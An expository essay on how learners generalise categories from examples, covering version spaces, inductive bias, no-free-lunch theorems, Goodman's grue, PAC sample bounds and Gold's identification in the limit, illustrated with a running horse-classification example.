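# Concept learning from examples: how a learner generalises a category such as horse, and where it fails

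## What is learned when a category is learned from examples?

Concept learning is working out a general category from particular examples. A child hears adults call some animals "horse" and others something else, and soon she can name a horse she has never seen before. A computer program can learn from several thousand photographs labelled "horse" or "not horse" and then sort new ones. Psychologists have run experiments on how people learn concepts for over a century, and computer scientists have written programs for the task since the early 1960s. Philosophers, who want to know what a concept is, have been interested in the subject for longer.

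People need categories because they can tell apart far more things than they could deal with one by one. *A Study of Thinking* (Bruner, Goodnow and Austin, 1956) gives the example of colour, where people can distinguish seven million shades but most use only about a dozen words for them. In the book's words, to categorise is "to render discriminably different things equivalent". Someone who has learned the category of houses can then recognise a new house without having to learn separately that it is one.

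### The task and its vocabulary

An instance is one thing the learner has to sort, such as an animal, a photograph or a day. The learner may get it as a list of features like height and weight, or as an image or a text. A label indicates whether the instance belongs to the category. Instances labelled "horse" are positive examples, those labelled "not horse" are negative examples, and together they are the training examples. The learner uses these to produce a classifier, which is anything that takes an instance and returns a label.

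Computer scientists define the goal just as sparsely. Tom Mitchell's *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* (1997), a chapter of his textbook on machine learning, treats a concept as a function *c* that assigns 1 (yes) or 0 (no) to every instance in a set *X*. The learner has to find a function *f* such that *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*, although it has seen *c*'s value only for the training examples. The concept can also be treated as the subset of *X* to which *c* assigns 1. On this definition, the concept of a horse is only a complete list of yes and no answers.

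Suppose the learner gets only two features of each animal, its shoulder height in centimetres and its weight in kilograms, so that every animal is a point on a graph. To use invented but realistic numbers, a riding horse might stand 160 cm and weigh 500 kg, while a dairy cow might stand 145 cm and weigh 680 kg. If twenty of each are plotted, the horses and cows form two groups that a straight line can separate, for instance the line where weight equals four times height. The classifier returns "horse" for any animal that weighs less than four times its height. The cutoff is 640 kg for the riding horse, which is therefore classified as a horse, and 580 kg for the dairy cow, which is too heavy to be.

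That line is the decision boundary, which separates the instances the classifier accepts from those it rejects. Some boundaries are simpler. *Concept Formation*, a paper from Lund University that describes categories as regions in a space of measured dimensions, mentions the point "now", which by itself divides time into past and future. Other boundaries are much harder to picture. A black-and-white photograph a thousand pixels wide and a thousand high is a list of a million brightness values, so it is a point in a million-dimensional space. An image classifier's boundary is a surface in that space.

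The boundary fits all forty examples, which were all labelled correctly, but it also divides the parts of the sheet where no example fell. A dining chair 90 cm high that weighs 5 kg is classified as a horse, and so is a calf of the same height that weighs 100 kg. A Shire, a very heavy breed of draught horse, might stand 175 cm and weigh 950 kg, and would be classified as a cow.

### The set and the condition

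The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to. Different descriptions, or conditions for belonging, can pick out the same set. On a farm where all the horses wear head collars and no other animal does, "is a horse" and "wears a head collar" have the same extension. Putting a head collar on a cow would add the cow to the extension of "wears a head collar" but not to that of "is a horse".

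We can count how often this happens in Mitchell's main example, where the learner has to predict on which days Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. Six attributes describe each day. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and the air temperature, humidity, wind, water temperature and forecast have two possible values each. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 possible days. The learner's candidate rules form its hypothesis space, and each rule places one constraint on each attribute. A constraint can require a particular value, allow any value, or allow none. The sky therefore has five possible constraints and every other attribute has four, which gives 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 5,120 ways to write a rule.

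Yet these 5,120 rules pick out only 973 different sets of days. A rule that allows no value for at least one attribute matches no day, so 4,148 of the rules share one extension, the empty set. Someone who saw only how a learner sorts days could not tell which of those 4,148 rules it held. It is therefore useful to reserve "category" for the set and "concept" for the learner's way of representing it, whatever form that takes.

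### Measuring error

Training error is the share of training examples that a classifier gets wrong. With *n* examples, it is the number of cases where *f*(*x*) differs from *c*(*x*), divided by *n*. A learner can reduce this error to zero just by memorising the examples, which doesn't help it classify a new horse. Mitchell describes a rote learner that stores each example with its label, looks up any instance it meets again, and does not classify anything else.

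The error that matters most is the probability that the classifier will mislabel a new instance drawn from wherever people will use it. No one can calculate this probability directly, because that would require the right label for every such instance. Learning from examples therefore relies on the assumption that a rule which fits a sufficiently large set of training examples well will also fit unobserved instances well. Mitchell calls this the inductive learning hypothesis.

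Developers check the assumption with a test set, labelled examples held back from training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. If the height-and-weight classifier mislabels 30 of 1,000 test animals, its measured error is 3%, and standard sampling theory gives a range of roughly 2% to 4% for its error on the whole population the test set represents. This range is valid only if the test animals were drawn at random from that population and nobody moved the line after looking at them.

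The 3% applies only to the population the test animals were drawn from. If they all came from a riding stable or a dairy, it describes riding horses and adult dairy cows. We can't infer from it how well the learner classifies Shires or calves, because none of them could have been sampled. Researchers call this kind of difference between the training instances and those the learner meets later a distribution shift, and a test set taken from the same collection as the training set cannot detect one.

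A high test score does not show that a learner will do as well on examples gathered in a different way. The best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that researchers consider it essentially solved. That accuracy, about thirteen mistakes in ten thousand digits, is for digits collected, scaled and centred in the same way as the training digits. It does not estimate accuracy on house numbers photographed from a moving car. Hardt lists poor transfer to the real world among the standard complaints about such benchmarks, though his book also tries to explain why they have worked as well as they have.

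### The other use of the word "concept"

Psychologists and philosophers usually take having a concept to involve more than sorting things correctly. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Concepts*, describe concepts as the building blocks of thoughts, which play a part in categorisation, inference, memory, learning and decision-making. They treat this as fairly uncontroversial, but there is still dispute about what kind of thing a concept is.

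Inference is the easiest of the extra demands to see. Lyle (1974), in *Psychological Differentiation and Strategy Choice in Bruner's Concept Attainment Tasks*, quotes a definition from later in *A Study of Thinking*, which describes a concept as a network of inferences leading from an object's observed properties to its class, and from there to properties not yet observed. In Lyle's example, someone sees that an object is red, shiny and roundish and has a stem, concludes that it is an apple, and then expects it to have brown seeds in the middle and to bruise if it falls on a hard floor.

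Experimenters can separate learning to sort items from learning to infer their features. In *Comparing methods of category learning* (2020), people learned artificial categories in one of two ways. Some saw an item's features and supplied the label, while others saw the label and most of the features and supplied the missing one. Which categories people found easy depended somewhat on the method, and those who filled in features relied more on rules built around the label. So people learn somewhat different things from sorting and inferring, at least for artificial categories.

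A concept may also have to support explanation. A person who knows what horses are can say why a lame horse is still a horse though it cannot gallop, or why a mare gives birth to foals and not calves. Many philosophers also hold that a concept refers to a kind of thing in the world, so a person who has the concept can be wrong about what falls under it. If she takes a distant mule for a horse, she is wrong about the mule, and her word "horse" still means only horses. A function from instances to yes or no, however, can be wrong only in the sense that it differs from another function that somebody has chosen as the target.

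*A Study of Thinking* contains both uses of the word. In its opening pages, Bruner, Goodnow and Austin infer that a person "has" a category from a common response to different things, as when someone says "moon" to both the full moon and the crescent. The response need not be verbal. They count an air-raid siren and a climbing peg that works loose as members of a category of dangerous situations because both may produce the same bodily alarm. By this standard the height-and-weight classifier has a category, but it has no concept by the definition that Lyle quotes, since it infers nothing further about an animal from the label "horse". Philosophers still argue over how much a learner needs before it has a concept.

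### From cards to photographs

The experiments behind the book used 81 cards laid out in a nine-by-nine grid, according to Lyle's description. Each card showed one, two or three figures in one colour (red, green or black) and one shape (square, cross or circle), inside one, two or three borders. The experimenter had a rule in mind, such as "three green figures", and pointed to one card that satisfied it. The participant then picked other cards, was told only "positive" or "negative" after each, and could guess the rule at any time.

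If the rule is a combination of attribute values, the opening card leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible rules, because each of its four attributes is either part of the rule or irrelevant, and at least one must be part of it. Suppose the card shows three green squares with one border. A careful player changes one attribute at a time. She picks three *red* squares with one border and hears "negative", so green matters. Three green *circles* with one border get "positive", so shape doesn't matter. Two more cards settle the number of figures and the number of borders. Bruner and his colleagues called this conservative focusing. Bolder players changed several attributes at once, which saves a turn after a "positive" but leaves it unclear after a "negative" which change mattered. Others guessed a whole rule and revised it as they went. In a pilot study with 29 people, Lyle found that sixteen instead gathered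 positive cards and looked for what the cards had in common.

Cards are unusual examples, though, because the experimenter decides the right answer to each problem beforehand, which nobody did for horses. Epstein (1982), in *Mythological Character of Categorization Research in Psychology*, observed that the classic studies all used contrived materials of this sort, and that psychologists had since given up the idea that categories have sharply defined boundaries.

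Computer scientists took up the task within a few years of the book. Hunt and Hovland made an early attempt to automate it in 1963, and Patrick Winston's 1970 doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, presented programs that learned concepts from scenes of toy blocks. From 1977 Mitchell developed programs that keep track of every rule still compatible with the examples. In work of this kind, a person chose the features and the language for writing rules. Neural networks trained on labelled photographs, which came to dominate image recognition in the 2010s, need neither. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network labels the photographs correctly, without anyone writing a rule. Researchers still use the older tasks to compare people with language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*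 (2025) gave a model a task that people had already done, judging whether other numbers up to 100 belong with a few examples, such as 2, 4 and 6. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that language models matched the way people learn logical rules from examples better than programs with built-in logic did.

### Two learners, one set of examples

All these learners, from the card player to the neural network, face a difficulty that Mitchell's water-sport problem shows in miniature. He gives the learner four days:

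| Sky | Air | Humidity | Wind | Water | Forecast | Enjoys sport? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Warm | Normal | Strong | Warm | Same | Yes |
| Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Warm | Same | Yes |
| Rainy | Cold | High | Strong | Warm | Change | No |
| Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Cool | Change | Yes |

Mitchell points out that a learner that simply finds a rule to fit its examples cannot tell whether other rules would fit them too. Suppose one learner concludes that Aldo enjoys his sport on sunny days, and another that he enjoys it on warm days. Both have a training error of zero, but they disagree about 48 of the 96 possible days: the 16 that are sunny and cold, and the 32 that are warm but cloudy or rainy.

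A test set may not distinguish the two learners. If Aldo lives in a place where sunny days are always warm and all other days are cold, the learners will agree on the next thousand days too, and if one gets a perfect score, so will the other. The same problem can occur with photographs. Suppose every horse in a collection stands on grass and no other animal does. One classifier trained on the collection may learn to recognise horses and another to recognise grass, and no photograph in it will show which is which.

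## Why do the examples not settle the category by themselves?

The learners that settled on sunny days and on warm days had each found one of the six rules that fit Aldo's four days. The other four rules require two or all three of sun, warmth and a strong wind. In *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, Mitchell calls the set of rules that fit every example so far the version space, and his candidate-elimination algorithm keeps track of it. A small case worked by hand shows how a wrong rule can stay in the version space even when the learner makes no mistakes.

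### The horse with a tag

Suppose a program has to learn "horse" from photographs described by four yes/no features: hoofs, a mane, stripes, and a photographer's tag in the corner, which some real horse photographs used for training carried. The hypothesis space is the set of conjunctions, which are rules that require particular values for some features and ignore the others. For each feature, a rule can require "yes", require "no" or ignore it, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rules. Adding a rule that rejects every photograph brings the total to 82.

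| Example | Hoofs | Mane | Stripes | Tag | Horse? | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged horse | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 16 |
| Cow | Yes | No | No | No | No | 12 |
| Zebra | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 10 |
| Lion | No | Yes | No | No | No | 9 |

The algorithm stores only the most specific and the most general of the surviving rules, since all the others lie in between. After the tagged horse, the most specific rule is "hoofed, maned, unstriped and tagged". Every surviving rule has to accept this horse, so it can only require conditions from those four. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, from the one with all four conditions to the one with none, which accepts everything.

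The negative examples then narrow the general end. The rule with no conditions wrongly accepts the cow. The cow differs from the tagged horse only in lacking a mane and a tag, so a surviving rule must require a mane or a tag, and the most general rules are now "maned" and "tagged". The zebra also has a mane, so "maned" becomes "maned and unstriped". That rule still accepts the lion, so it becomes "hoofed, maned and unstriped". The rule "tagged" stays unchanged because none of the three animals has a tag.

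Nine rules remain. One is "hoofed, maned and unstriped". The other eight all require the tag, alone or with some of the other conditions. If the program is then shown an untagged photograph of an ordinary horse, eight of the nine rules reject it. Mitchell suggests that a learner that has to answer anyway can take a majority vote of the remaining rules, which gives the most probable answer if every rule was equally probable to begin with, but in this case the majority is wrong.

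More examples of the same sort don't help. An untagged non-horse can have four other combinations of features, but showing the program all four removes no rules, because the nine rules already reject them. A tagged car labelled "not horse" removes two rules, "tagged" and "tagged and unstriped", and leaves seven. An untagged horse labelled "horse" removes every rule that requires the tag and leaves only one, with or without the car.

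An untagged horse would be a poor first question, though, because only one of the nine rules accepts it. Mitchell advises a learner that can choose its own questions to pick an instance that half the surviving rules accept and half reject, so that either answer removes half of them. A learner that follows this advice would start with something like a tagged zebra, which four rules accept and five reject, then ask about something like a tagged cow, and reach the untagged horse third at the earliest.

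### A learner with no bias

The nine rules agree on many cases. All of them reject an untagged fish, so the program can rule it out as a horse without having been shown a fish. But it can do so only because it assumes that some conjunction describes the category.

Mitchell considers a learner that takes nothing for granted and allows every possible category. Four yes/no features give 16 possible instances and therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible categories. The four examples fix the answer for four instances and leave twelve open, so 2¹² = 4,096 categories still fit. Of these, 2,048 include the fish and 2,048 leave it out, because each category that includes the fish has a counterpart that differs only in leaving it out, and both fit the examples. The same is true of the untagged horse and every other instance the learner hasn't seen. A vote among the remaining categories would therefore tie on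 any unseen instance, and the learner can't classify it until someone tells it the answer.

So a learner that generalises must have an inductive bias, a reason beyond the examples to prefer one candidate to another. Mitchell defines it as the smallest set of assumptions that would turn the learner's guesses into deductions. If the candidate-elimination program answers only when the vote is unanimous, its bias is the single assumption that the category is one of the 82 conjunctions. If that assumption is true and the labels are correct, it follows logically that the fish is not in the category.

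Learners with stronger biases classify more new examples. Mitchell's rote learner, which only looks up stored examples, has no bias and can classify neither the fish nor the untagged horse. Candidate elimination rejects the fish but leaves the horse unclassified. A third program, Find-S, classifies every new example by the most specific rule that fits, here "hoofed, maned, unstriped and tagged", so it rejects the fish and, wrongly, the horse.

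*Lecture 2*, a set of course slides from McGill University, distinguishes bias in the language used to write rules from bias in how a program searches through them. Find-S has both kinds. The slides also list where a good bias might come from, including knowledge of the subject and of how the training data was produced. Someone who knew that one photographer had taken all the horse pictures would leave the tag out of the features, but the program can't work this out from the four rows of its table.

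A bias can be wrong. In Mitchell's example, three days differ only in the sky, and Aldo enjoys his sport on the sunny and cloudy days but not on the rainy one. None of the 973 possible rules fits, because a conjunction that accepts both sunny and cloudy days must ignore the sky, and then it accepts the rainy day as well, so the version space is empty. Wrong labels or a poor choice of features can also empty it. Grooms shave the manes of polo ponies, so an untagged polo pony has hoofs, no mane, no stripes and no tag. The cow has the same features, so no rule that uses them can tell the two apart.

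### No free lunch

Mitchell's tie concerns a learner that treats all categories alike. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved what became known as the no-free-lunch theorems, which cover every learner, including those with strong biases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label each kind tasty or not. A learner tries six kinds and has to predict whether the other two are tasty.

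Four of the 256 possibilities agree with what the learner has tasted, one for each way of labelling the last two bowls. Whatever it predicts for those two, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in one, so its average error is one half. The same is true for any six bowls with any results, so averaged over all 256 possibilities, every learner has an error of one half on bowls it hasn't tried. A learner that predicts the opposite of any pattern it finds does just as well as one that follows the pattern.

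Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. The problem is that his average gives each of the 256 possibilities the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the next bowl is always fifty-fifty however many the learner has tasted. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers a different weighting has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he hasn't justified his own, and that it isn't clear what it would even mean for the universe to assign probabilities to learning problems. Their argument seems stronger, because equal weights are also an assumption about the world, and a very pessimistic one.

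A weaker version of the theorem holds without averaging. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. In the tagged horse example, a program that ignores tags does well if the intended category is "horse", but if the category is "pictures by this photographer", a program that requires the tag is the one that does well. The four examples are the same in both situations. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) restates this as a formula in which a learner's performance depends on how well its preferences match the categories it encounters.

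One reply is that the categories people meet are unusually simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Nearly all possible data are complex by this measure. At most one string of bits in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. An average over all possible labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. Real data are simpler, and Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of many real datasets far below the length of the plain list.

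Goldblum and colleagues also argue that neural networks share this bias towards simplicity. They arranged the columns of data tables, on subjects such as airline delays, as pixels and trained a network designed for images on them. It generalised well, although the "images" had no spatial structure. The probability that the language model GPT-3 gave to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce it. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random weights, tended to produce simple repetitive sequences. This is decent evidence that the pessimistic average over all possible problems is irrelevant in practice, and Goldblum and colleagues say that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in discussions of how to build models.

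A preference for simple rules doesn't tell a learner what counts as simple. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and that any preference can be rewritten as a preference for short descriptions in a suitable language. When rules are written using the four features, "tagged" is one condition long and "hoofed, maned and unstriped" is three, so a learner that prefers the shortest rule picks "tagged".

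### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had described much the same problem in ordinary words by the 1940s. If someone has examined a thousand emeralds and all were green, it seems reasonable to conclude that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue". *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a teaching text from the University of Notre Dame, defines a thing as grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. All thousand emeralds are also grue, so by the same reasoning all emeralds are grue, and the next one found will be blue.

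Something is "grue" if it is green and first observed before 2030, or blue and first observed later. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but one first observed after 2030 can't be both. This doesn't require any emerald to change colour. "Horse" has similar rivals, such as the category made up of horses photographed before 2030 and cows photographed later. More examples can't rule out every such rival, because there is always another with a later date.

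Goodman argued that "grue" is no more artificial than "green", even though its definition mentions a time. He added a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before now and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before now, and otherwise bleen", so for that speaker "green" is the word that mentions a time. The logical form of the definitions doesn't favour either pair of words, just as no description language is the correct one for measuring simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Nelson Goodman* describes the lesson as a need to separate projectible predicates, which support predictions about new cases, from those that do not.

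Goodman drew that line by looking at how often people had used a word in past predictions. They have used "green" in many and "grue" in none, so "green" is entrenched. This describes what people do fairly well, but it doesn't explain why they came to use "green" in the first place, and it is of little help to a child or a program with no record of past predictions.

W. V. Quine argues, in a passage quoted in the article *Natural kind*, that "a standard of similarity is in some sense innate". An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without a built-in sense of which things are alike, Quine says, no animal could form a habit, because every new stimulus would be as much like the old one as any other. Two green emeralds look alike to us, while a green emerald and a blue one don't, whatever we call them. In another passage,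 reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine adds that this sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection, and that science gradually replaces it with better standards.

This explains quite well why people don't think in terms of "grue". It also suggests why a child would probably never learn the tag rule. Two horses look alike to her with or without a few letters in the corner of the picture, whereas the program's table gives the tag its own column, just as it does the mane. But Quine's answer is itself an inductive bias, and one can ask how it evolved.

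Ebtekar and colleagues study this question with a toy model. Each creature in an infinite population has a fixed table that gives one of 19 responses to each of 19 inputs. The right response is always to repeat the input, and creatures that respond wrongly die. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors respond correctly to those three. If the original population contained every possible table in equal numbers, selection on those inputs doesn't change how likely a survivor is to get a new one right, so on day four only one survivor in 19 does, which is no better than chance.

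They suggest that real evolution avoided this problem because it never started from equal numbers of simple and complicated responses. Molecules fall into simple arrangements more often than complicated ones, so simple responses were common from the beginning and selection could build on that bias. If so, natural selection can strengthen a bias but can't create one. Quine's account requires some patterns to have been more common than others before anyone existed to notice them, which is plausible, though the examples don't prove it.

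### How many examples are enough

Once somebody has chosen a hypothesis space, mathematics does offer a guarantee. Computer scientists call it "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. The learner chooses a tolerable error ε and a tolerable risk δ of ending up with something worse. If the hypothesis space *H* contains |*H*| candidates, it is enough to have *m* examples, where

*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

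In the proof, a rule is bad if its error on new instances is greater than ε. A bad rule has less than a 1 − ε chance of agreeing with one randomly drawn example. Its chance of agreeing with all *m* examples is less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). Since there are no more than |*H*| bad rules, the chance that at least one of them agrees with all the examples is at most |*H*|e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this to be no larger than δ and taking logarithms gives the formula. Every rule left in the version space then probably has an error of at most ε, so the learner can pick any of them.

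With ten yes/no features, there are 3¹⁰ + 1 = 59,050 conjunctions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 10.99, and ln(1/0.05) is about 3.00, so for an error of at most 10% (ε = 0.1) and a 5% risk of failure (δ = 0.05), the formula gives 140 examples. The same features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible instances, and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ categories if the learner drops its bias and allows every one. The formula then gives 7,128 examples, about seven times the number of instances. Plain memorising would be quicker, since a rote learner would on average have met nine-tenths of the instances after about 2,360 random draws if all were equally common.

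The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a restricted hypothesis space can still be very large. With ε at 0.1, doubling the number of candidates requires only seven more examples. Goldblum and colleagues use this to argue that developers can safely compare very many models on one test set. With 100 million models and 20,000 test examples, they calculate a better than 99% chance that the chosen model's measured error is within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. They use a version of the bound for cases where no candidate fits perfectly. This version requires 700 examples instead of 140 to limit the true errors of the 59,050 conjunctions to at most ten percentage points above their training errors.

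The guarantee of 140 examples assumes that the target category is in the hypothesis space. If it isn't, there may be no rule left for the guarantee to apply to, as with Aldo's sunny and cloudy days. The theory can't determine which space a learner should choose. Sterkenburg argues in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) that learning guarantees justify a method relative to a chosen set of candidates, and that no set has an absolute justification.

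The formula also assumes that the examples and all later instances are independent random draws from the same source. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. If every horse in the source has a tag and nothing else does, the rule "tagged" has zero error there, and no number of examples from it will rule it out. Suppose instead that one photograph in a thousand shows an untagged horse. There is an 87% chance that none of the 140 examples is such a photograph, so the learner may well keep a rule that rejects every untagged horse. That rule is wrong only once in a thousand times, which meets the 10% standard, but the guarantee no longer applies when someone uses the rule on another photographer's pictures.

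### Why counting candidates fails for neural networks

A neural network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can be in at most 2^32,000,000 states. For that many states, the formula gives a sample size of more than 220 million examples. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, including horses, has only 60,000 examples, yet networks of this size and larger learn to sort it well.

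As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, an experiment that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published in 2017 makes it hard to believe that training only ever reaches a small part of that enormous space. Zhang's team replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones, so that there was no pattern to learn, and ordinary networks still fitted the training examples almost perfectly. They inevitably failed on new images. The same networks trained on the true labels also fitted their examples almost perfectly, but did well on new images. The set of available candidates was the same both times, so its size can't explain why the networks generalised only when trained on the true labels.

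Many researchers now think that training tends to find simple networks among all those that fit the examples. Goldblum and colleagues use this idea to bound the error on new cases. They assign each candidate network a weight in advance, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and for image networks trained on tabular data the bound comes close to the measured error. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual rule with its accuracy on new cases. The two positions are compatible, because the bound is valid for any weights fixed beforehand, including weights that favour convoluted rules. The bound is useful when training finds rules with a high weight, and whether it does has to be checked by experiment for each kind of network and data.

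## What do negative examples add to positive ones?

A learner that sees only horses can't find out that its idea of a horse is too broad. Suppose a child thinks "horse" means any hoofed animal. Every horse that adults point out to her has hoofs, so every example fits her guess. If her guess had been too narrow, such as that all horses are brown, she would have found her mistake the first time an adult pointed out a grey one. In the tagged-horse example, too, only the negative examples could eliminate rules that were too broad.

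Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, describes the same difficulty in learning a language. A child learning English could in principle arrive at a larger language that includes every English sentence plus others such as "Kicked Mary the boy". Nothing she hears would contradict it unless someone told her which sentences are wrong. Children don't end up with such languages, and linguists and philosophers have long argued about why.

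### Gold's endless stream

In 1967 E. Mark Gold turned this question into a mathematical problem in *Language Identification in the Limit*. He wanted a precise model of learning to speak a language, and he treated a language as a set of strings of symbols. His results also apply to any other category whose possible instances you can number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The learner knows a class of candidate categories, one of which is the target. It receives examples one at a time, without end, and names a candidate after each. It succeeds if from some point on it always names the target. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) note in their survey *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* that, in general, the learner cannot tell when it has reached that point. A class is identifiable if one learner succeeds for every category in it, whatever order the examples come in.

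Gold compared two kinds of example stream. A "text" contains only positive examples and includes every member of the target at least once, in any order and with any repeats. An "informant" includes every possible instance, each labelled as in or out of the target.

With an informant, a simple method works for any countable class, one whose categories can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one. The learner names the first category on the list that agrees with every label so far. Suppose the target first appears at number 50. Each of the 49 categories before it misclassifies at least one instance, and the stream will eventually show that instance with its correct label. Once the labels have ruled out all 49, the learner names the target and never has a reason to change.

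A learner that works down a list of hypotheses and keeps the first one that fits its examples can get stuck if it sees only positive examples. If "hoofed animal" is number 12 on the list and "horse" is number 50, no example of a horse will ever rule out "hoofed animal".

Gold proved that for some classes no cleverer method exists either. Suppose the class contains every finite set of whole numbers, and also the set of all whole numbers. An opponent who chooses the examples can defeat any learner:

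1. The opponent shows the number 1 over and over. This is a complete text for the set {1}, so a learner that can identify {1} has to name it at some point.
2. As soon as the learner does so, the opponent shows the number 2 over and over. Everything so far fits {1, 2}, so the learner eventually has to name that set.
3. The opponent moves on to 3, then 4, and continues in the same way.

If the learner ever fails to name the next finite set, the opponent keeps repeating the same number forever, and the learner fails on that set. If the learner names each one, the stream goes through all the whole numbers, so it is a text for the infinite set. But the learner has then named a finite set infinitely often, so it never settles on the infinite set.

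Without the infinite set, the class would be easy to learn, because the learner could just name the set of numbers it had seen. Johnson stresses that the proof covers every possible learner, whatever its biases, strategies or memory. The difficulty comes from categories that lie inside one another, not from how complicated each category is. If no two categories in an infinite class share a member, a learner can identify the right one from a single example.

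### Tell-tales and the subset principle

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes of categories a learner can identify from positive examples alone. Every category *L* in the class must have a tell-tale, a finite set *T* of members of *L* such that no category in the class contains *T* and is a proper subset of *L*.

In a class of three nested categories (Arabian horses, horses and hoofed animals), any Arabian is a tell-tale for the first, because the class has no smaller category. A Shire is a tell-tale for "horse", because the only smaller category excludes it, and a cow is likewise a tell-tale for "hoofed animal". If the target is "horse", a learner that names the smallest category containing all its examples will say "Arabian horse" until it sees a Shire, and "horse" from then on. The set of all whole numbers in Gold's example has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers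 is itself a smaller category in the class.

The rule of guessing the smallest category that fits the examples is called the subset principle. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes how Angluin's method applies it to any finite class of categories. The learner orders the candidates so that smaller ones come before any larger ones that contain them, and names the first that fits. This always works eventually, but no fixed number of examples is enough, because an opponent can show a thousand Arabians and then either continue with Arabians or show a Shire. If someone drew the examples at random from the category, a thousand Arabians in a row would be strong evidence against "horse", but Gold's streams can come in any order.

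The subset principle protects a learner from guessing too broadly, but it can make the learner guess too narrowly. Mitchell's program Find-S follows this principle, which is why it required the tag. Some classes of categories also have no single smallest category that fits the examples. A grey Arabian, for instance, belongs to both "Arabian horses" and "grey horses", and neither category contains the other.

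Lange and Zeugmann proved that a learner can identify some classes only if it sometimes drops a guess that no example has contradicted. In the class they used to show this, whether a category has smaller ones inside it depends on whether a certain computer program ever stops running. If a learner could identify this class by changing its guess only when an example contradicted it, anyone could use that learner to find out which programs stop, which no algorithm can do.

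Allowing several guesses at once helps somewhat. In *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) consider a learner that names *k* categories at each step and needs only one of them to be right. Suppose the class of candidates consists of the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one integer. One guess isn't enough for this class, but two are. The learner puts the integers in a fixed order, and at each step it names the full set and the set that leaves out only the first integer in that order it hasn't yet seen. If the class also includes the sets that leave out two integers, two guesses are no longer enough. In general, *k* guesses are enough exactly when the class can be split into *k* classes, each of which a learner could identify with one guess.

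### Making horses without knowing where horses end

A learner might not need to identify the category. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's stream of positive examples but changed the task. After each example the learner produces an instance, and it succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only members of the target that it hasn't yet seen. They proved that one method works for every countable class of infinite categories, including those where identification is impossible.

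In one example, the candidates are evenly spaced sequences of integers. All continue upwards forever, and some also continue downwards forever. A learner that has seen 5 and 8 can safely produce 11, 14, 17 and so on, because every candidate that contains 5 and 8 also contains those numbers. But no learner can identify the target, because if the lowest number seen so far is −10, the sequence may stop there or continue lower.

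That learner uses the overlap of all the remaining candidates. Similarly, after seeing a few Arabians, a learner can safely produce another Arabian, whether the category is Arabian horses, horses or hoofed animals. In some classes the overlap contains nothing new, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan needed a more general method. At step *t* the learner takes the first *t* candidates on its list and discards any that don't contain all the examples seen so far. It calls a remaining candidate "critical" if it lies inside every remaining candidate earlier on the list. It then produces an unseen member of the last critical candidate.

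This works because any candidate listed before the target that doesn't contain the whole target lacks some member of it, and is ruled out once that member appears in the stream. Eventually every remaining candidate before the target contains it, which makes the target critical. Any critical candidate further down the list must lie inside the target. So once the learner has also reached the target on its list, everything it produces is correct, although it never knows which candidate is the target.

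A learner can produce valid examples of a category without knowing where the boundary lies, because its examples may come from an ever smaller part of that category. An artist who paints only Arabians, for example, will always paint horses but may not know whether a Shire is one.

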